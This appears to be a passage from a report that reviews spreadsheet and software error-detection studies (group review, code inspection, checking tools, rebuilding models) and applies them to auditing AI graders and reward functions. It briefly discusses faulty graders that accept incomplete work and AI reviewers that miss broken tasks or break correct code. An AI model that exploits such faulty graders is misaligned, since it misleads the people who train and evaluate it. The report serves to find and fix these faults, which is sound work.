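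In group review, the meeting itself seems to add little. According to *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), Panko's groups gained only by pooling the errors their members had already found. The study also took students who had worked alone in a different experiment and combined the results of every possible set of three. On average, the combined results covered 81 percent of the errors. A developer could probably get most of the benefit of group review by having three people check separately and merging their lists.

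People also make fewer errors when they build a spreadsheet in groups. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (1996), Panko and Halverson had 132 business students build a projected income statement. Students working alone made errors in 5.6 percent of cells, pairs in 3.8 percent and groups of four in 1.9 percent, although the difference between pairs and individuals could have been due to chance. The groups were very good at avoiding omissions, which reviewers rarely find later. They were worse at catching typing errors, because the other members were often looking away when one mistyped.

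Powell and colleagues cite a 1997 article by Panko and Halverson as evidence that groups found two thirds of the errors in a finished spreadsheet and individuals found one third. This may be a mix-up with the 1996 paper, which has a similar title but describes only building spreadsheets. In that paper, groups of four made about two thirds fewer errors than individuals, and pairs made about one third fewer.

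A later experiment compared individuals with groups of three. A table in *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing errors* (Chadwick and Sue, 2008) gives cell error rates of 4.6 percent for individuals and 1.0 percent for groups. Errors turned up in 86 percent of the individuals' spreadsheets and 27 percent of the groups'. *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development* (Panko and Halverson, 2001) notes that the groups could have reduced errors further. The groups that worked together most smoothly, with the most satisfied members and the loosest leadership, were more likely to make errors. They may have argued less about doubtful formulas, but with only 15 groups this is a guess.

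### Code inspection

Code inspection adds a procedure and a speed limit to group review. Fagan developed it at IBM and published it in 1976. Panko describes seven steps:

1. Planning: a moderator chooses the inspectors, prepares the materials and schedules the meetings.
2. Overview: the team learns what the program is for and how it works.
3. Preparation: each inspector studies the code alone. Fagan wanted them only to understand it, but many companies now have them look for errors at this stage.
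4. Inspection meeting: one member may explain the code in other words while another records the errors. The team does not discuss how to fix them.
5. Process improvement: the team reports how long it took, how many errors it found and how serious they were.
6. Rework: the errors are corrected after the meeting.
7. Follow-up: someone checks the corrections.

The person who wrote the code is one of the inspectors. Teams usually have three or four members, read 100 to 200 lines an hour and stop after two hours.

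The speed limit comes from company records. In one set, teams that read 50 lines an hour found errors in 1.6 percent of lines, while teams that read 200 found them in 0.6 percent. In another, the rate fell from 3.7 percent at 150 lines an hour to 0.8 percent at 750. These figures may exaggerate the effect of speed, since teams may read simple code faster and simple code has fewer errors to find. Team size also mattered in a third set of records, where teams of three found errors in 1.8 percent of lines and teams of four in 2.8 percent.

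One round of inspection typically finds 60 to 80 percent of the errors in a program, so companies inspect more than once and also run tests.

Hicks's audit of a spreadsheet model at NYNEX found 45 errors, in 1.2 percent of about 4,000 cells, before the company released the model for use. Most were logic errors, according to Panko. The developer first explained each part of the model to a team of three. The team then checked the formulas and cell references, studying some cells in detail and comparing neighboring cells against them. It also ran test data through some parts of the model. If the team did as well as software inspectors usually do, it missed between 11 and 30 more errors.

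Inspection takes a lot of time. Panko and Ordway report that students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with some 20 unique formulas. At that pace, a spreadsheet with 193 unique formulas would take each inspector about seven hours, or a team of three about 22 hours in total. The Tuck auditors spent a little over three hours on an average spreadsheet. In the experience that Aurigemma and Panko describe, commercial inspections use teams of three to five and take around 50 hours per person. The time required helps explain why few spreadsheet users do group inspection, which Panko calls an "unpleasant medicine".

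### Checking software

Checking programs make it possible to search for errors with less effort. Some flag individual cells that break a rule, such as a formula that refers to a blank cell. Others draw a map of the sheet. In the maps that the Tuck auditors used, an F marks an original formula and an arrow marks a copy of the formula to its left. The auditors' instructions, *Auditing Protocol 8.1* (2006), were to look for breaks in the pattern. If a row has an F, several arrows and then another F, someone may have overwritten a copied formula by mistake.

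In the Tuck audit of 50 spreadsheets, the auditors recorded which procedure led them to each of the 483 separate errors:

| Procedure, in the order used | Errors found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flags from XL Analyst | 14 | 2.9% |
| Maps from Spreadsheet Professional | 213 | 44.1% |
| Flags from Spreadsheet Professional | 166 | 34.4% |
| Reading the remaining formulas | 88 | 18.2% |

(The published counts add up to two fewer than 483.)

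Because the maps came first, any error that both a map and a careful reader would have revealed was credited to the map. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that reading would have found more errors if they had started with it. But the programs alone would have missed the 88 errors found by reading, as well as any that nobody found.

The Tuck group's last step was to try extreme inputs and see how the results changed. This was relatively ineffective, although the group had expected it to work so well that it first planned to do it early in each audit. One reason was that many spreadsheets did not clearly separate inputs, outputs and other numbers. This should be less of a problem for a grader, where the input is an answer and the output is a score.

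The auditing tool Spreadsheet Professional raised 62,719 flags, and 90 percent of them pointed to cells without errors, which is more than 1,100 false alarms per spreadsheet. It also missed 64 percent of the cells that had errors. Some rules were much more reliable than others, so an auditor could save a lot of time by turning off the worst ones. For example, of the 316 flags for references to blank cells, 285 pointed to real reference errors.

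Aurigemma and Panko got a far worse result from automated flags. They used the 44 student spreadsheets with 97 natural errors, of which human reviewers had found 54. Five other students, who knew where the errors were, ran Spreadsheet Professional and Excel's error checker on all 44 and judged whether the flags would have helped someone find each error. Across the two programs, the five students had 970 chances to credit a program with a useful flag. They did so five times, and all five credits came from the same student. Even by that student's count, the programs pointed to only about 5 percent of the errors.

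The two results can be partly reconciled because the spreadsheets contained different kinds of errors. The most common error in the Tuck audit was a typed number in a formula, which a program can recognize without knowing what the spreadsheet is for. Most of the students' errors came from a wrong plan for the income statement, and a wrong formula copied consistently across two years gives a program no inconsistency to detect. Aurigemma and Panko also did not test the maps, which had been the Tuck group's best tool. They suspect that the Tuck auditors missed many planning errors. If so, the table above overstates the programs' performance.

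Anderson's planted errors show how human reviewers and checking programs can complement each other. Eleven programs found 27 percent of the errors on average, compared with 37 percent for people. But the programs found the number stored as text 82 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for people, while people found a missing variable 58 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the programs. Taking the better of the two rates for each error gives an average of 46 percent, so a typical reviewer and a typical program together should find at least that share of the errors.

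That assumes the reviewer keeps reading after the program has finished. In *Auditing spreadsheets* (2016), Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues showed a mapping and flagging tool to eight auditors at a large Dutch accounting firm. Five liked the maps, and four had doubts about the flags. One auditor said that if the tool colored a sheet green, "then it will be correct". The study collected opinions and did not count errors, and Hermans founded the company that makes the tool, but the remark suggests that some reviewers may trust such software instead of checking further.

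False alarms can also do harm. In an experiment that Aurigemma and Panko cite, students who used a grammar checker wrote less grammatical papers than those who did not, because they often accepted its bad advice.

### Planning, checklists and experience

Some practices aim to prevent errors. Kruck gave some students one of three short sets of advice before they built a spreadsheet. One covered layout, another recommended simple formulas with no numbers typed into them, and the third told students to test their work, for instance with a calculator. Students without advice made 6.4 errors on average, while those given any one set averaged between 4.2 and 4.6. A reduction of about 30 percent is a good result for a page of advice, but most of the errors remained.

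Janvrin and Morrison spent an hour teaching students to draw a diagram of how data would flow through a workbook. In one experiment, students who used the method made errors in 7 percent of the links between sheets, compared with 10 percent for students who did not. A second experiment also found fewer linking errors but no effect on other kinds of error.

Giving reviewers a list of error types had mixed results. Purser and Chadwick asked professionals and students to find errors in spreadsheets, first without a list and then with one. With the list, participants found more qualitative errors, such as risky hard-coded numbers, but fewer of the quantitative errors that make a result wrong. Perhaps the list drew their attention to bad habits and away from the arithmetic. A company that judged the list by the total number of problems reported might have missed the drop in quantitative errors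 found.

Letting reviewers see the formulas did not help them find errors in Galletta's second experiment, and experience with spreadsheets has helped in some studies but not others. Practice at finding errors may help more. Teo and Lee-Partridge found that students improved as they searched more spreadsheets, especially at spotting logic errors and omissions.

Relying on people to notice errors as they use a model worked poorly. Only 13 of Teo and Tan's 70 students corrected any errors when they reused their spreadsheets, and the total number of errors rose.

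Users can also hide an error while trying to fix it. Clermont and colleagues noticed that accounting staff at the Vienna company checked figures very carefully, but when a figure looked wrong, they often typed the right number over the formula instead of finding the cause. The sheet was then correct for that month but wrong as soon as the inputs changed. A developer who patches a grader to accept one disputed answer, without asking why it was rejected, may be making the same mistake.

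### Rebuilding the model

A formula that looks reasonable to a reader can still be wrong. A test can show whether it gives the right answer, if the tester knows what that is. In a class exercise, Chadwick and Sue had students type three new exchange rates into a classmate's spreadsheet and check that the total became 4,773.99. A company's budget model usually has no known right answer to compare with. Software engineers call a source of right answers an oracle, and Panko considers the lack of one the most serious problem in testing spreadsheets.

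One way to catch errors is to have someone build the model again. Lukasik did this with two company spreadsheets and found that a result in one of them was off by 16 percent.

Rebuilding a spreadsheet can catch omissions that reading it cannot. Suppose the first builder forgets one of a company's ten costs. A second builder who works from the company's records, without seeing the first spreadsheet, will probably include it, and the two totals will differ. Even if the second builder forgets a different cost, the totals will almost certainly disagree. The method fails when both builders make the same mistake, as they may if the instructions are misleading. It also takes about as much work as building the original.

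A more limited check is to compare a model's results before and after a change. Panko recommends this for checking that new work hasn't damaged old parts, because the old results provide the expected answers. The comparison will normally miss errors that were already there. But a new version written separately can expose them, which is how an employee of AXA Rosenberg found the missing conversion.

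For answer keys, rebuilding means solving the problem again. An AI system can do this with little human effort, as in Zhang and colleagues' check of their training problems. But when the old and new answers disagree, someone still has to find out which, if either, is right.

### Asking the developer

Some formulas look wrong but are deliberate. When the Tuck group asked developers about the issues it had raised in their 25 spreadsheets, more than two thirds turned out not to be errors. The Vienna auditor, who had little bookkeeping experience, also asked the workbooks' creators beforehand how each workbook was meant to work.

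Asking therefore removes false alarms, and it can also reveal what a formula was supposed to do. Without that information, a reviewer can't recognize a formula that correctly calculates the wrong quantity. Code inspection includes an overview meeting for this purpose. Panko cites an experiment by Joseph confirming that the meeting is important for checking spreadsheets, especially those with complicated logic.

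The main risk is that the developer will explain away a real error. When the stakes are high, it seems wise to have someone else make the final decision.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can replace some of these people, at least for a first pass. The best AI reviewer in the study by Yang and colleagues found 72 percent of known bugs in public software. That is within the range for a round of team inspection, although the two figures come from very different code.

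In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human engineers and AI agents supervised by a researcher reviewed the same 286 flagged tasks. The agents' review confirmed 200 as broken, and the engineers confirmed 249. If the engineers were always right, the agents' review missed at least 49 of the 249 broken tasks, or about 20 percent.

The engineers may have been too strict, but "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a flagged task. They were also more likely to find several faults in one task. The agents' review fell furthest behind on tests that accept incomplete work, which is worrying for anyone who trains a system on them.

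False alarms matter as much for AI reviewers as for older software. Suppose a developer has 2,000 graders, of which 200 are faulty. An AI reviewer finds 72 percent of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 faulty graders | 144 | 56 |
| 1,800 sound graders | 180 | 1,620 |

More than half of the flags are false alarms. Checking all 324 flagged graders is still much less work than reading all 2,000, and it lets a person fix 144 faulty ones, but another 56 remain in use. Checking a random sample of the unflagged graders would roughly estimate how many faulty ones were missed.

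AI review of mostly correct code is safer if the reviewer reports problems and a person or a test decides whether to accept each change. In the study by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was allowed to change Claude Opus 4.7's programs, most of which were already correct, and it broke more of them than it corrected.

### Rules for whole organizations

Some institutions require checks instead of leaving them to each developer. The US Army Corps of Engineers had legal trouble after opponents of its projects inspected its planning models and found errors. According to Aurigemma and Panko, the Corps now has a team that includes experts in both the subject and the software inspect new models, which takes a few hundred hours per model.

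The British government tightened its rules after modeling errors contributed to the collapse of the 2012 competition to run trains on the West Coast main line. The Macpherson review of 2013 called for a named senior owner for each important model, and the government's Aqua Book explains how officials should check their analysis. Redwood suspected that Anthropic may have had nobody responsible for checking all the training tasks, and a named owner would also address that problem.

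It is hard to tell from error counts alone whether such rules work. If reviewers start looking harder, they will find more errors even if people are making fewer. A fair test would audit similar models from before and after the change with the same method, and check whether people followed the rules. Chadwick and Sue report that in the experience of Butler, the British tax auditor, businesses rarely wrote down good spreadsheet practice and largely ignored it when they did.

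### Practices already used on graders and rewards

Researchers have used several of these practices to find errors in AI objectives:

| Practice | Where it found errors |
|---|---|
| Several people judge each item | OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench tasks |
| AI flags problems and people decide | SWE-bench Pro |
| A checklist | Zhu and colleagues' ten benchmarks, Knox and colleagues' driving rewards |
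| Trying answers known to be right or wrong | The *Veritas* audit of graders |
| Solving the problem again | Zhang and colleagues' optimization problems |

Checklists seem to have worked better here than in Purser and Chadwick's spreadsheet study, perhaps because the questions were more specific. A reviewer who is asked whether a car that crashes scores higher than a parked one knows exactly what to calculate, which a list of general error types doesn't make clear. Testing with known answers also avoids the oracle problem, because the tester knows what score each answer should get.

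These audits show that the practices can find errors, but most don't show what share of errors each practice finds or which practice is best. OpenAI's comparison of agents and engineers is an exception, though even there nobody knew the true number of broken tasks. A company could learn more by planting errors in copies of its own reward code, randomly assigning reviewers to different methods, and counting the errors each group finds.

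The case for using full code inspection and group building on reward functions rests on analogy with software and spreadsheets. The analogy is close for inspection, because it was designed for program code and reward functions are often short enough to read at the recommended speed. It is weaker for group building, because the experiments used students and a small accounting exercise. Spreadsheet maps are the least likely to work for reward functions, because they depend on rows of copied formulas, which reward functions don't have.
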